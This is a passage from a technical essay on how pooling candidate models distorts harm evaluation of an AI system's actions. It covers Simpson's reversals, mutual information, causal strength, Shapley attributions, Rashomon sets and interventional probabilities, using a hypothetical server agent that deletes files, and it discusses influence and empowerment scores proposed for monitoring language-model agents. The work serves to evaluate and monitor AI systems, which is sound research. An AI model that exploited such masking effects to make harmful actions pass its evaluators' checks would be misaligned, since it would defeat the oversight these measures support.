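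The US House of Representatives vote on the Civil Rights Act of 1964 shows the same pattern in real data. *Correlation and Simpson Conversion in 2 × 2 × 2 Contingency Tables* (Linusson and Stamps, 2018) breaks the vote down by party and region.

| | Democrats voting yes | Republicans voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Northern states | 144 of 152 (95%) | 137 of 161 (85%) |
| Southern states | 8 of 91 (9%) | 0 of 11 (0%) |
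| All states | 152 of 243 (63%) | 137 of 172 (80%) |

Democrats supported the bill at a higher rate than Republicans in each region but at a lower rate overall. The sign reversed because both parties' support was far lower in the South than either party's was in the North, and 37% of the Democrats came from the South, compared with 6% of the Republicans. The region corresponds to the candidate model, and the party corresponds to the action.

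When the two ranges of risks overlap, a reversal is possible but not certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a converse result by Mittal that for any such set of risks, some choice of subgroup sizes produces a reversal. For the server risks, a reversal requires the weight of Model 1 to be more than 25 percentage points higher after a deletion than after a day without one. In the example it is 60 points higher. With equal prior weights, deletion rates of 65% and 35% would be enough.

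*Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle* adds that one of these two weights must be above one half and the other below it, but a reversal can also occur when both are above one half. Suppose the evaluator gives Model 1 a prior weight of 75%, and the AI system deletes files on 60% of days in Model 1 and 20% in Model 2. The weight of Model 1 is 90% after a deletion and 60% after no deletion. With the same server risks, the mixture gives an outage rate of 19% with a deletion and 21% without, which is still a reversal.

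A model with very little weight can also cause a reversal. Suppose the evaluator gives 99% weight to a model in which the AI system acts on half of all days and the action doubles the risk of harm from 1% to 2%. The remaining 1% goes to a disaster model, in which the system acts on one day in a hundred and the risk is 90% with the action and 89% without. In the mixture, the risk is 2.0% with the action and 2.7% without. The action looks protective, although it raises the risk in both models, because conditioning on its absence nearly doubles the weight of the disaster model. An evaluator who adds an extreme hypothesis as a precaution may therefore get a less cautious score.

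An association can also reverse more than once. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) defines distributions in which the direction of an association changes each time the analyst accounts for one more factor, and proposes a geometric way to construct them. A candidate model may itself be an average over finer hypotheses, such as old and new disks, and splitting it could change the sign again. So even when all candidate models agree on the sign, it could be wrong if they leave out a relevant factor.

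### How often reversals occur

An evaluator might reasonably ignore reversals if they were very rare. Linusson and Stamps report the best-known estimate of how often they occur, which Pavlides and Perlman published in 2009. Pavlides and Perlman considered tables of three yes/no variables, which have eight cells, one for each combination, and treated every set of eight probabilities adding up to one as equally likely. They found by simulation that 1 in 60 tables, or about 1.7%, contains a reversal in either direction. They also published a proof by Hadjicostas that the figure is exactly 1/60.

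The answer depends on how one draws the tables. *Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle* compares the 1.7% with 2.7% under the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that gives more probability to tables with some cells near zero. Its preferred distribution gives such tables even more probability and yields 4.3%. The paper concludes that judging by the aggregate will often be reasonable, but that the paradox is too common to dismiss as a curiosity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more doubtful about such estimates, since their value depends on whether the sampling assumptions are sensible.

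Uniform random tables are not sensible for an AI system that acts on the information it has, because in them how often the system acts in a model is unrelated to how dangerous that model is. A real system may act on information connected to the danger, such as the drainage system's sensor reading.

A calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the weight of Model 1 after an action and q its weight after no action, with p greater than q. If the models' four risks are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, as they are in these tables, integrating over them gives the probability of a reversal:

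(p − q)² / (12 · p · (1 − q)).

Averaging this over the values of p and q in the random tables gives 1/60 again. But the share of tables with a reversal rises steeply as the tables become more like the server example. Each row below keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| Condition on the random tables | Share with a reversal |
|---|---|
| No condition | 1.7% |
| The action raises the risk in both models | 3.3% |
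| Model 1 has a weight of 80% after an action and 20% after no action | 9.4% |
| The risk without the action is lower in Model 1 than in Model 2 | 19% |
| Model 1's risk with the action is below Model 2's risk without it | 56% |

The fourth row describes a cautious AI system, which acts mostly where the background risk is low. Suppose the server system checks the power supply and usually postpones deletions when the voltage is unstable. It would then delete files often in Model 1 and rarely in Model 2, and its caution would make the deletions look safer than they are. The last row is also realistic, because evaluators tend to choose candidate models with widely different background risks.

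Human decision-makers produce the same pattern. Nehmiz considers real examples of Simpson's paradox rare, but discusses one from kidney surgery, which Julious and Mullee described in 1994. Open surgery succeeded more often than a less invasive method for small stones (93% against 87%) and for large ones (73% against 69%), yet less often overall (78% against 83%). Large stones are harder to treat, and they made up 263 of the 350 open surgeries but only 80 of the 350 cases treated by the other method. Harder cases tended to get open surgery, and a table filled in at random would show such a link between treatment and difficulty only by chance.

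Conversely, a protective action can appear harmful in the mixture if the AI system takes it mainly when danger is high. Suppose the server system can switch to a backup power supply, which lowers the outage rate by 10 points, from 55% to 45% where the main supply is poor and from 15% to 5% where it is good. The system switches to backup on 80% of days in the model with the poor supply and on 20% of days in the other. With equal weights, the mixture gives an outage rate of 37% on days with a switch and 23% on days without one. An evaluator who blocked switching because of these figures would raise the risk of an outage in both models.

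## Mutual information: false signals and missed ones

Mutual information measures how strongly two variables depend on each other, but unlike a correlation or a difference in risk, it has no sign. It is useful for outcomes with many possible values, such as the text an AI system writes, but an evaluator can't use it to tell a harmful action from a protective one. In a mixture of models, it can also be positive for an action that has no effect and zero for one that causes harm.

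### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A yes/no variable that is "yes" with probability p has entropy

ent(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂ (1 − p).

Here ent(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p, because the usual symbol, H, already stands for harm. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain event has none. In the server example where deletions have no effect, outages occur on 30% of days in the mixture, so their entropy is ent(0.3) = 0.8813 bits.

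Someone who learns whether a deletion took place will revise that 30% to 18% or 42%. Each happens on half of the days, so the average entropy that remains, written ent(H | A), is half of ent(0.18) plus half of ent(0.42). Mutual information is the reduction in entropy:

I(A; H) = ent(H) − ent(H | A) = 0.8813 − 0.8308 = 0.0505 bits.

Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when A and H are independent. Here it is only a twentieth of a bit, but it measures the same dependence that the chi-squared test easily detected in 1,000 runs.

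Conditional mutual information, I(A; H | M), is the weighted average of the mutual information within each candidate model. In this example it is zero, so all of the mixture's 0.051 bits are false dependence.

### Splitting the information by model

Suppose someone wants to work out whether the AI system acted, and can learn both the identity of the model and whether harm occurred. The total information about the action is the same in either order. Learning the model first gives I(A; M) + I(A; H | M). Learning the outcome first gives I(A; H) + I(A; M | H). Setting these equal and rearranging,

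I(A; H) = I(A; H | M) + I(A; M) − I(A; M | H).

The last two terms compare how much the action reveals about the model before and after someone learns the outcome. Their difference can be positive or negative, so the mutual information computed on the mixture may be higher or lower than the mutual information within the models.

If action and harm are independent in every model, the first term on the right vanishes. The last term is never negative, so I(A; H) is at most I(A; M). The same argument with A and H exchanged shows that it is at most I(H; M), and therefore

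I(A; H) ≤ min( I(A; M), I(H; M) ).

If action and harm are independent within each model, any mutual information between them in the mixture comes from differences between models, so it can't exceed the information that either variable provides about the model's identity. Deletion rates of 80% and 20% give I(A; M) = 0.278 bits, and outage rates of 10% and 50% give I(H; M) = 0.147 bits. The actual value, 0.051 bits, is well below both. An evaluator who finds a mixture value above the bound can conclude that action and harm depend on each other in at least one model, but a value below it doesn't show whether they do.

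Two variables can have the maximum possible mutual information even when neither affects the other. *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) describes a source that produces 0 or 1 with equal probability and two devices that copy it without affecting each other. The copies share 1 bit of mutual information, the most that two yes/no variables can share.

Mutual information has no sign, which matters most when averaging reverses the direction of an effect. In the server example where a deletion adds 10 points to the risk in both models but appears to lower it in the mixture, the mixture's mutual information is 0.017 bits, about twice the within-model average of 0.008. An evaluator would see a somewhat stronger influence but could not tell from mutual information that its direction had changed.

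### A harmful deletion with zero mutual information

The deletion rates stay at 80% and 20%, as in that example, and Model 1's outage rates stay at 15% with a deletion and 5% without. Model 2's outage rates fall to 19/60 (31.7%) with a deletion and 13/60 (21.7%) without. A deletion still adds 10 percentage points to the outage risk in each model. With the models weighted equally, 3,000 simulated days give the following counts, ignoring random variation.

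| | Model 1 | Model 2 | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a deletion | 1,200 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Outages in those runs | 180 (15%) | 95 (31.7%) | 275 (18.3%) |
| Runs without a deletion | 300 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| Outages in those runs | 15 (5%) | 260 (21.7%) | 275 (18.3%) |

The mixture's risk is 18.3% either way, so its mutual information is exactly zero. The between-model covariance of −0.016 cancels the average within-model covariance of 0.016. In bits, the mutual information decomposes as 0.009 + 0.278 − 0.287 = 0.

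Masking is worse than a false signal because it leads an evaluator to clear a harmful action, which nobody then has a reason to look at again. A false signal makes the evaluator investigate or restrict a harmless action, and the investigation may well uncover the mistake. A larger simulation only brings the estimated mutual information closer to zero, and other measures of dependence fail too, because action and harm are independent in the mixture.

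Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but near-cancellation is much more likely. If Model 2's risk without a deletion were anywhere between 18% and 26%, and a deletion still added 10 percentage points, the mixture's mutual information would stay below 0.001 bits.

### Randomising the action

An evaluator who controls the simulation can replace the AI system's own choices with random ones, using the same action rate in every model. The action then reveals nothing about the model, so I(A; M) = 0 and the decomposition becomes

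I(A; H) = I(A; H | M) − I(A; M | H) ≤ I(A; H | M).

When the distribution of the action is the same in every model, mutual information is known to be a convex function of the conditional distribution of harm given the action. Its value for an average of models therefore can't exceed the average of its values for the individual models. If it is zero in every model, it is also zero in the average, so averaging doesn't create a false signal.

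Mutual information measured on the mixture can still understate the influence. If a coin toss decides whether to delete files in the masking example, the mixture's outage risks are 23.3% and 13.3%. Their difference is the correct 10 points, but the mixture's mutual information is 0.012 bits, below the average of 0.015 bits within the models. Part of the mixture's uncertainty about outages comes from not knowing which model is correct, so knowing whether the files were deleted reduces the uncertainty less.

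Averaging can remove all of the mutual information if the effect has opposite directions in different models. Suppose a deletion raises the risk from 20% to 40% in one model and lowers it from 40% to 20% in the other. Each model then has 0.035 bits of mutual information, but an equally weighted mixture has none, because its risk is 30% with or without the deletion. An evaluator who gives the models equal weight is right to expect no change on average, but would be wrong to conclude that deletions don't matter, because the deletion changes the risk in both models.

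### Measures built to be causal

Ay and Polani compare measuring influence to tracking a river's water with a dye that doesn't occur in it naturally. Their measure, information flow, uses P(h | do(a)), the probability of harm when someone sets the action from outside:

I(A → H) = Σ P(a) · P(h | do(a)) · log₂ [ P(h | do(a)) / Σ P(a′) · P(h | do(a′)) ],

where the outer sum runs over actions and outcomes and the inner one over actions a′. If the association inside each candidate model is causal, P(h | do(a)) is the average of the models' risks with the original weights. Information flow is then the mutual information of a randomised experiment at the mixture's action rate. It gives no false signal, but it understates influence for the reason just described.

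Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, object to this understatement. In their example, the output is the exclusive-or of two inputs: it is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If the inputs are independent fair coins, setting one of them leaves a 50% chance that the output is 1, so its information flow is zero. Yet once the other input is known, this one determines the output. Ay and Polani's definition also allows the analyst to fix the other input, which for an evaluator means fixing the candidate model. Information flow then becomes I(A; H | M). But if the AI system almost always acts in one model and almost never in another, its action hardly varies within either, and I(A; H | M) is near zero however much damage the action does.

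The alternative that Janzing and colleagues propose, causal strength, measures how much would change if someone cut the connection between action and harm. They illustrate it with a vaccine that often fails in old people, who also ask for it more often. Cutting the connection means handing out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age and intention. Causal strength is the divergence between infections under people's own choices and infections under the random allocation, within each age group. For an AI system's action and a set of candidate models it is

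Σ w(M) · P(a | M) · P(h | a, M) · log₂ [ P(h | a, M) / Σ P(a′) · P(h | a′, M) ],

with the outer sum over models, actions and outcomes. It is never less than I(A; H | M), and the two are equal if the action is independent of the model. The server examples give the following values in bits.

| | No effect | Reversal | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information in the mixture | 0.051 | 0.017 | 0 |
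| Conditional mutual information | 0 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| Information flow | 0 | 0.009 | 0.012 |
| Causal strength | 0 | 0.013 | 0.014 |

Causal strength is the best measure for an evaluator who wants to know whether the action matters in the candidate models. But calculating it requires the risk of harm for combinations of action and model that may never occur. If the AI system always deletes files in Model 1 and never does in Model 2, the masking example's risks still give a causal strength of about 0.014 bits, but the calculation uses the risk from a deletion in Model 2. Janzing and colleagues assume that such risks are defined, and warn that observational data can't supply them. Causal strength also isn't a share of responsibility. According to *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020), it meets its own postulates but doesn't attribute influence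 among several causes.

*Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) instead uses causal information gain, which is the entropy of the outcome before the action is set minus the average entropy afterward. *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024) contrasts this with mutual information, which comes from observing the variable. An action with no effect scores zero because it leaves the entropy unchanged, but some harmful actions also score zero. If the AI system never acts and harm has a probability of 10%, forcing an action that raises it to 90% produces no gain, because the two probabilities have the same entropy.

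Rare actions are a separate problem because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the action. If the AI system acts on one day in a thousand, the value is at most about 0.011 bits, even if the action makes a disaster certain. Channel capacity avoids this by taking the maximum mutual information over all action distributions. Janzing and colleagues describe capacity as potential influence and mutual information as factual influence. They prefer mutual information, partly because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate. That preference seems questionable for harm, because an evaluator may care most about what an action could do if the AI system started taking it more often.

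### Influence scores for AI agents

Researchers first used many of these measures as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) describes an algorithm that rewards agents for influencing each other. The algorithm substitutes other actions an agent could have taken, computes how a second agent would respond to each, and rewards the first agent for the divergence between the second agent's actual response and its average response. In expectation, this reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions in a given situation.

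In one game that Jaques and colleagues studied, an agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so a second agent could learn from that movement about apples outside its own view. The first agent was then really influencing the second. But if both agents could see the apple, their movements might be associated without either affecting the other. Jaques and colleagues therefore condition on the second agent's view and internal memory, and note that leaving out necessary variables would reintroduce confounding.

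Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, detect when a robot arm can affect an object. They compute the conditional mutual information between the action and the object's next state, given the current state, but replace the robot's own policy with uniformly random actions. They do this because stored data may come from a mixture of policies, and they want a measure that doesn't depend on which policy was acting. In a simulated pick-and-place task, the score identified moments of influence with an average precision of 0.96, against 0.77 for a rule based on physical contact. The method intervenes on the action, but it relies on a transition model learned from recorded data. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also uses uniformly random actions and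 applies the same idea to influence between agents.

Several newer measures condition on actions the agents chose themselves. *Causal-Aware Intelligent QoE Optimization for VR Interaction with Adaptive Keyframe Extraction* (2025) adapts Seitzer and colleagues' score to virtual reality but averages over the agent's own policy. *Wanting to be Understood* (2025) rewards agents for mutual information between their recent actions and what another agent later observes, as computed from records of their interaction.

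*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) makes the most direct use of mutual information for evaluation. Empowerment is an agent's influence on future states, and *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its classical definition as a channel capacity. Song and colleagues instead use recorded runs under the agent's own policy to estimate the mutual information between actions and future states, given the current observation, so they also condition on the action. They propose using this score for monitoring. When a language-model agent had to find login details on a hidden page, typing valid details scored 0.268 bits on average and typing invalid ones scored −0.094 bits. The negative values come from the approximation.

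A false signal could enter through the agent's goal. In Song and colleagues' grid game, each run has a randomly chosen goal that the estimator never receives. A move reveals something about where the agent is heading, and therefore about the positions it will reach through later moves. The goal plays the same role as the candidate model, so some of the measured information may not be an effect of the move itself. Song and colleagues report other failures. One model scored high on a web task partly because 40% of its runs went to external websites. In a retail task, smaller models scored higher because they made up varied invalid commands, which produced varied error messages.

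Randomising something other than the action doesn't solve the problem. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes experiments by Riedl in which groups of ten language-model agents proposed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. Riedl randomised the prompts, but the information measures conditioned on the agents' observed behaviour. Every agent received the same "too high" or "too low" feedback, which could make their guesses statistically dependent even if no agent influenced another.

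Other recent work measures influence by setting the action. *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers an agent that responds to the average action of its neighbors. The method replaces that average with one neighbor's action and measures the change in the agent's policy.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, measure influence in teams of language-model agents by resetting a run to the moment before a message, inserting an alternative, and letting the other agents finish. Influence is the mutual information between the inserted message and what the later agents write. A value near zero means the later agents are ignoring the message. Estimates from few runs are biased upward, by about (n − 1)/(2C) in natural-log units for n alternatives and C runs in total. With four alternatives and four runs of each, the bias is about 0.14 bits, more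 than any value in the server examples. Chen and colleagues correct for this bias when they measure influence on the final answer.

The rerun is exact only if the record includes everything that affects what follows. Chen and colleagues give no guarantee if the outcome depends on an outside world that a reset can't restore. Even in a simulator that resets perfectly, an evaluator can get an influence of zero for a message that matters in every candidate model if they draw a new model for each rerun and pool the results.

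## Attribution scores computed from an averaged model

Attribution scores divide a prediction among its inputs. If a predictor puts the risk of an outage at 15% on a day when the average is 30%, attribution scores split the 15-point gap between the AI system's action and its context, such as the power supply. A predictor here is any function that turns inputs into a probability of harm, whether derived from candidate models or fitted to data. Unlike mutual information, attribution scores have a sign, so averaging can produce the wrong sign.

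### Regression coefficients

The simplest attribution score is the slope in a linear regression of harm on the action. With a yes/no action and no other inputs, the slope equals the difference in risk between taking the action and not taking it. In the server example where a deletion adds 10 percentage points to the risk in both models, the slope is +0.10 in each model but −0.14 in the pooled runs.

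The omitted-variable formula explains the gap. Let B be 1 in runs from Model 2, where the power supply is poor, and 0 in runs from Model 1. A single equation then covers both models:

P(h | A, B) = 0.05 + 0.10 · A + 0.40 · B.

A regression on A alone has to replace B with the best guess that A allows. Model 2 supplies 80% of the runs without a deletion and 20% of the runs with one, so the best guess is 0.8 − 0.6 · A. Substituting this for B gives

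0.05 + 0.10 · A + 0.40 · (0.8 − 0.6 · A) = 0.37 − 0.14 · A.

The slope is therefore 0.10 + 0.40 × (−0.6) = −0.14. In general, leaving out a variable adds a bias equal to that variable's own effect on harm multiplied by its slope on the action.

### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley devised a rule in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a game among players who had cooperated. Applied to a predictor f, the players are the inputs. Let v(S) be the average prediction when the evaluator knows only the inputs in the set S. The Shapley value of input i is the change in v when i joins, averaged over every order in which the n inputs could arrive:

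φᵢ = Σ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S of the other inputs. The values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

If the action is the only input, its Shapley value is the prediction with the action minus the average prediction. For a deletion in the server example, this gives the following scores.

| Predictor | Prediction with a deletion | Average prediction | Score |
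|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 15% | 13% | +0.02 |
| Model 2 | 55% | 47% | +0.08 |
| Mixture's P(h given the action seen) | 23% | 30% | −0.07 |
| Models' predictions averaged with unchanged weights | 35% | 30% | +0.05 |

A deletion adds 10 points in both models, but Model 1 gives a smaller score than Model 2 because deletions are routine in Model 1, so its average prediction already includes most of their effect. The last two rows differ because only P(h | a) uses model weights updated after a deletion.

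Because the scores must add up to the overall gap, their total has the same sign as the gap. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) applies an additive method to graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, a well-known case of Simpson's paradox. Women's overall admission rate was 30.35% and men's was 44.52%. The method attributes +14.51 points to the numbers of applicants and −28.68 points to the numbers admitted, which sum to the overall gap of −14.17 points. To explain the paradox, the paper also has to use a matrix of finer contributions.

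### Conditioning on inputs or setting them

With two or more inputs, computing v(S) requires choosing how to treat the inputs outside S. One option is to condition, which means averaging over the values those inputs have when the inputs in S take their observed values. The other is to set the inputs in S and leave the distribution of the rest unchanged.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates the difference between conditioning on an input and setting it. In its example, two inputs always match, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The predictor returns the first input and ignores the second. Suppose both are 1. With conditioning, learning the second input reveals the first, so the expected output rises from 1/2 to 1. If the first is already known, learning the second changes nothing. Averaging the two changes gives the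 unused input a score of 1/4. With setting, its score is zero.

The same thing happens in the server example if the predictor takes both the deletion and the power supply as inputs. On a day with a deletion and a good supply, the prediction is 15%, against an average of 30%. Conditioning on the deletion alone lowers the prediction from 30% to 23%, and adding the deletion when the supply is known raises it from 13% to 15%. Conditioning therefore gives the deletion a score of half of −0.07 plus half of 0.02, or −0.025. Setting the deletion raises the prediction from 30% to 35%, or from 10% to 15% when the supply is known, which gives a score of +0.05. Conditioning produces the wrong sign even though the evaluator has recorded the variable that distinguishes the models.

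But setting the inputs can't correct a misleading predictor. If the predictor is the mixture's P(h | a), its only input is the action, so there are no other inputs to average over and both methods give −0.07. Janzing and colleagues say explicitly that they mean setting an algorithm's inputs, not changing anything in the world outside the computer.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, think this leaves out too much. They also set the inputs in S, but they let the other inputs respond as they would in the real world. In one of their examples, the season affects the temperature, which affects bicycle rentals, and the predictor uses only the temperature. Janzing and colleagues' method gives the season no credit, while theirs gives it some. If two inputs only share a cause, as obesity and sleep apnea might share a genetic one, setting one doesn't change the other,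 and their method then gives no credit to an input that the predictor ignores. Conditioning can't distinguish inputs that share a cause from inputs that affect each other.

An evaluator who wants to count harm that an action does through its context should prefer Heskes and colleagues' version. If a deletion slows a backup and the slow backup causes outages, a predictor that takes both as inputs might rely entirely on the backup. But their version requires knowing which inputs affect which. In the server example, disk size rather than the power supply determines how often the AI system deletes files, so both versions give the deletion +0.05.

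### Shared and pooled backgrounds

The background distribution supplies values for the inputs that v(S) leaves open. It is also the baseline for comparison, so changing it can change a score's sign. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) gives an example in which one feature appears to protect an applicant from rejection, but only relative to the average over the training data.

A Shapley value that sets inputs is a weighted sum of the predictor's outputs at particular points. If all candidate models share one background, the points and their weights are the same for every model. When the models' predictions are averaged with fixed weights, the score of the averaged predictor is therefore the same average of the models' scores, a property Heskes and colleagues call linearity. A score that is positive in every candidate model stays positive. This isn't guaranteed for the mixture's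 P(h | a), because its weights on the models change with the action.

Candidate models often imply different backgrounds, though, and an evaluator may pool them. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) shows that the score against a distribution of reference points is the average of the scores against the single points. Together with linearity, this means that a score computed from averaged predictions and a pooled background is

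Σ w(M) · w(M′) · φ(predictions of M, inputs of M′),

summed over every pair of models. The terms in which M and M′ differ are cross terms, which evaluate one model's predictions on another model's inputs.

When the deletion is the only input, the cross terms do not distort the score in the server example. Model 1's predictions on Model 2's inputs give +0.08, Model 2's predictions on Model 1's inputs give +0.02, and the average of all four terms is still +0.05.

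Attribution scores computed from an averaged model can reverse the sign of an effect when the predictor has a second input. Suppose the predictor also records whether the disk is full. The disk never fills up in Model 1 and is full on 90% of days in Model 2. In both models, the AI system deletes files on half of all days, whether or not the disk is full. When there is free space, a deletion raises the outage risk from 5% to 10% in Model 1 and from 45% to 50% in Model 2. Model 2's risks are the same when the disk is full. Although the disk never fills up in Model 1, its simulator still returns risks for a full disk, 60% without a deletion and 10% with one, because deleting files makes room. For a deletion on a day with free space, the four terms are as follows.

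| | Model 1's inputs | Model 2's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1's predictions | +0.025 | −0.099 |
| Model 2's predictions | +0.025 | +0.025 |

Their average is −0.006, so the deletion looks slightly protective. The whole reversal comes from Model 1's predictions about full disks, to which Model 1 assigns zero probability. The evaluator can avoid the reversal by scoring each candidate model against its own inputs and then averaging the scores, which gives +0.025.

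A related problem arises when several organisations train a predictor together. *Achieving Transparency in Distributed Machine Learning with Explainable Data Collaboration* (2022) reports that participants with different background data can get inconsistent scores. Its solution is to take a common reference value from data they already share. A common reference would also make the candidate models' scores comparable, but it would have to be a day that every model allows to keep out predictions like Model 1's for a full disk.

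### Agreement among equally good predictors

An evaluator can keep only the attributions on which all good predictors agree, instead of averaging the predictors. Statisticians call a group of nearly equally accurate predictors a Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently.

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) measures how much a predictor relies on an input by scrambling that input and dividing the new error by the original error. A ratio of 1 means that the predictor doesn't rely on the input, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling it doubles the error. The paper reports the lowest and highest ratios in the Rashomon set. It applies this method to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, by studying predictors that reproduce its scores reasonably well.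 It concludes that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in the scores, assuming that at least one of these predictors relies on those inputs as much as COMPAS does.

A range of error ratios doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the prediction. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, therefore look for agreement among models on the sign of each score and on which of two inputs matters more. In a test with invented data, they trained five neural networks on four inputs. They designed the data so that the first two inputs were equally important and the fourth had no importance. Averaging the networks gave the second input a score of 4.65 and the first 3.90. Four of the five networks also ranked the second input higher, but the one that didn't was the second most accurate. Requiring agreement removed this false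 ranking. It also removed the fourth input, because the networks disagreed about its sign.

Laberge and colleagues also analysed the sale prices of 1,446 houses. For the cheapest house, which sold for about $52,000, the best-fitting predictor gave a clearly negative score to the lack of a garage. The sign of that score varied among all the predictors with nearly the same error, so Laberge and colleagues left the score out of the explanation.

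They prove that if the scores are linear, any ranking on which the whole Rashomon set agrees also holds in the average of an ensemble drawn from that set. An evaluator who applied the agreement rule to the two server models would correctly report that a deletion raises the risk. But the rule fails if the predictors come from the pooled runs. Without a record of the power supply, every accurate predictor learns the pooled outage rates, so they all agree on the wrong sign. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) criticises earlier Rashomon methods for this lack of robustness to unobserved confounding and extends the approach to deal with it.

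Disagreement is common even without a confounder. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of predictors that met its accuracy standard and found that 35.4% of pairs agreed on predictions but disagreed substantially on attributions. The range also depends on which kinds of predictor an analyst includes. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compared a Rashomon set of decision trees with a broader one that included neural networks and boosted trees. One feature's importance was near zero or near one for most predictors in the first set, but between 0.25 and 0.6 for most in the broader set.

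Some researchers see averaging as the remedy for this instability. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Rankings from single predictors can flip up to half of the time. Averaging the scores over an ensemble makes the rankings stable, but it reports interchangeable inputs as tied. This stability doesn't correct a sign reversal, because predictors fitted to the same pooled runs all give −0.07.

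Other work reports a distribution of scores. *RoSHAP* (2026) argues for keeping the full distribution across samples and resamples. *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* (2025) points out that an interval around the scores of one fixed predictor is too narrow because it leaves out uncertainty about the predictor itself. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) starts from a probability distribution over predictors and derives the mean and covariance of their Shapley values.

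For the server example, such a distribution would put equal weight on +0.02 and +0.08, which is more informative than their average of +0.05. But the distribution has to be over the candidate models, because resampling the 1,000 pooled runs would only make the −0.07 look precise, with a standard error of about 0.014.

### Averaging coefficients across regressions

Ecologists have argued for years about a similar practice. They often fit several regressions with different sets of inputs and average each input's coefficient, weighting each regression by how well it fits. Cade (2015), in *Model averaging and muddled multimodel inferences*, calls this invalid whenever the inputs are correlated. In one of Cade's examples, regressions predict the college grades of 20 students from up to four earlier results. The coefficient for high school English is 0.779 when it is the only input, 0.011 alongside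 the two SAT scores, and 0.088 with all four inputs.

Cade argues that an average of coefficients has no defined units, because a "unit change" in an input means something different in each regression. A coefficient describes the effect of changing the part of an input that the other inputs don't predict, and that part varies less as more correlated inputs enter the regression. The standard deviation of the SAT mathematics score is 166 points on its own, but 115 after allowing for the other three inputs. Cade accepts averaging predictions, which have the same meaning in every regression.

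Walker replied in *A Defense of Model Averaging* (2017) that the coefficients are comparable if each estimates the same causal effect. In simulations, averaged coefficients became more accurate relative to those of the full regression as the correlation between inputs increased. *An even more compact defense of coefficient model averaging* (2018) gives the example of a pill that affects blood pressure. Regressions with different inputs all estimate the pill's effect, each with its own unknown bias from omitted confounders.

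Walker seems to be right about the units. In the server example, the slope is +0.10 in a regression that includes the power supply and −0.14 in one that doesn't, and both are changes in outage probability per deletion. Their equally weighted average is −0.02, which still has the wrong sign because averaging only halves the bias of −0.24. After 1,000 runs, weighting by fit would put nearly all the weight on the regression that includes the power supply, but only if somebody had recorded it.

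Averaging the slopes of the two candidate models, instead of averaging the models themselves, gives the correct +0.10. *Considerations for assessing model averaging of regression coefficients* notes that this practice assumes the same parameter exists in every regression. The candidate models meet that condition because each slope is the effect of a deletion with the power supply held fixed.

*Does model averaging make sense?*, an ecologist's response to Cade, defends averaging coefficients in some cases and says averaging predictions is always acceptable. That is reasonable advice for forecasting, but a sound forecast can still yield a misleading attribution score, such as the −0.07 computed from the mixture for a deletion.

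## Observing an action versus choosing it

In the server example where a deletion adds 10 percentage points to the risk in both models, the mixture gives an outage probability of 23% on days with a deletion and 37% on other days. An engineer watching the servers can use these figures to forecast outages, but deciding whether the AI system should delete files requires different figures, computed from the same candidate models with different weights.

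### Two ways to weight the models

The observed-action probability, as before, weights each model by its probability given the action:

P(h | a) = Σ w(M | a) · P(h | a, M).

The chosen-action probability applies when someone sets the action from outside, and it keeps the original weights:

P(h | do(a)) = Σ w(M) · P(h | a, M).

This is the adjustment formula of causal inference, applied to the identity of the model. It assumes that setting the action leaves the model weights unchanged, which holds here because no action can change which model is true. It also assumes that nothing else inside a model links the action to the harm, so that P(h | a, M) is the same whether someone observes the action or sets it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an ideal intervention as one that determines a variable's value so that the value no longer depends on the variable's other causes. An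 engineer who orders a deletion without checking the disks intervenes in this sense, because disk size then has no effect on whether the deletion happens.

| | Weight of Model 1 | Weight of Model 2 | Outage probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion observed | 0.8 | 0.2 | 23% |
| No deletion observed | 0.2 | 0.8 | 37% |
| Deletion chosen | 0.5 | 0.5 | 35% |
| No deletion chosen | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |

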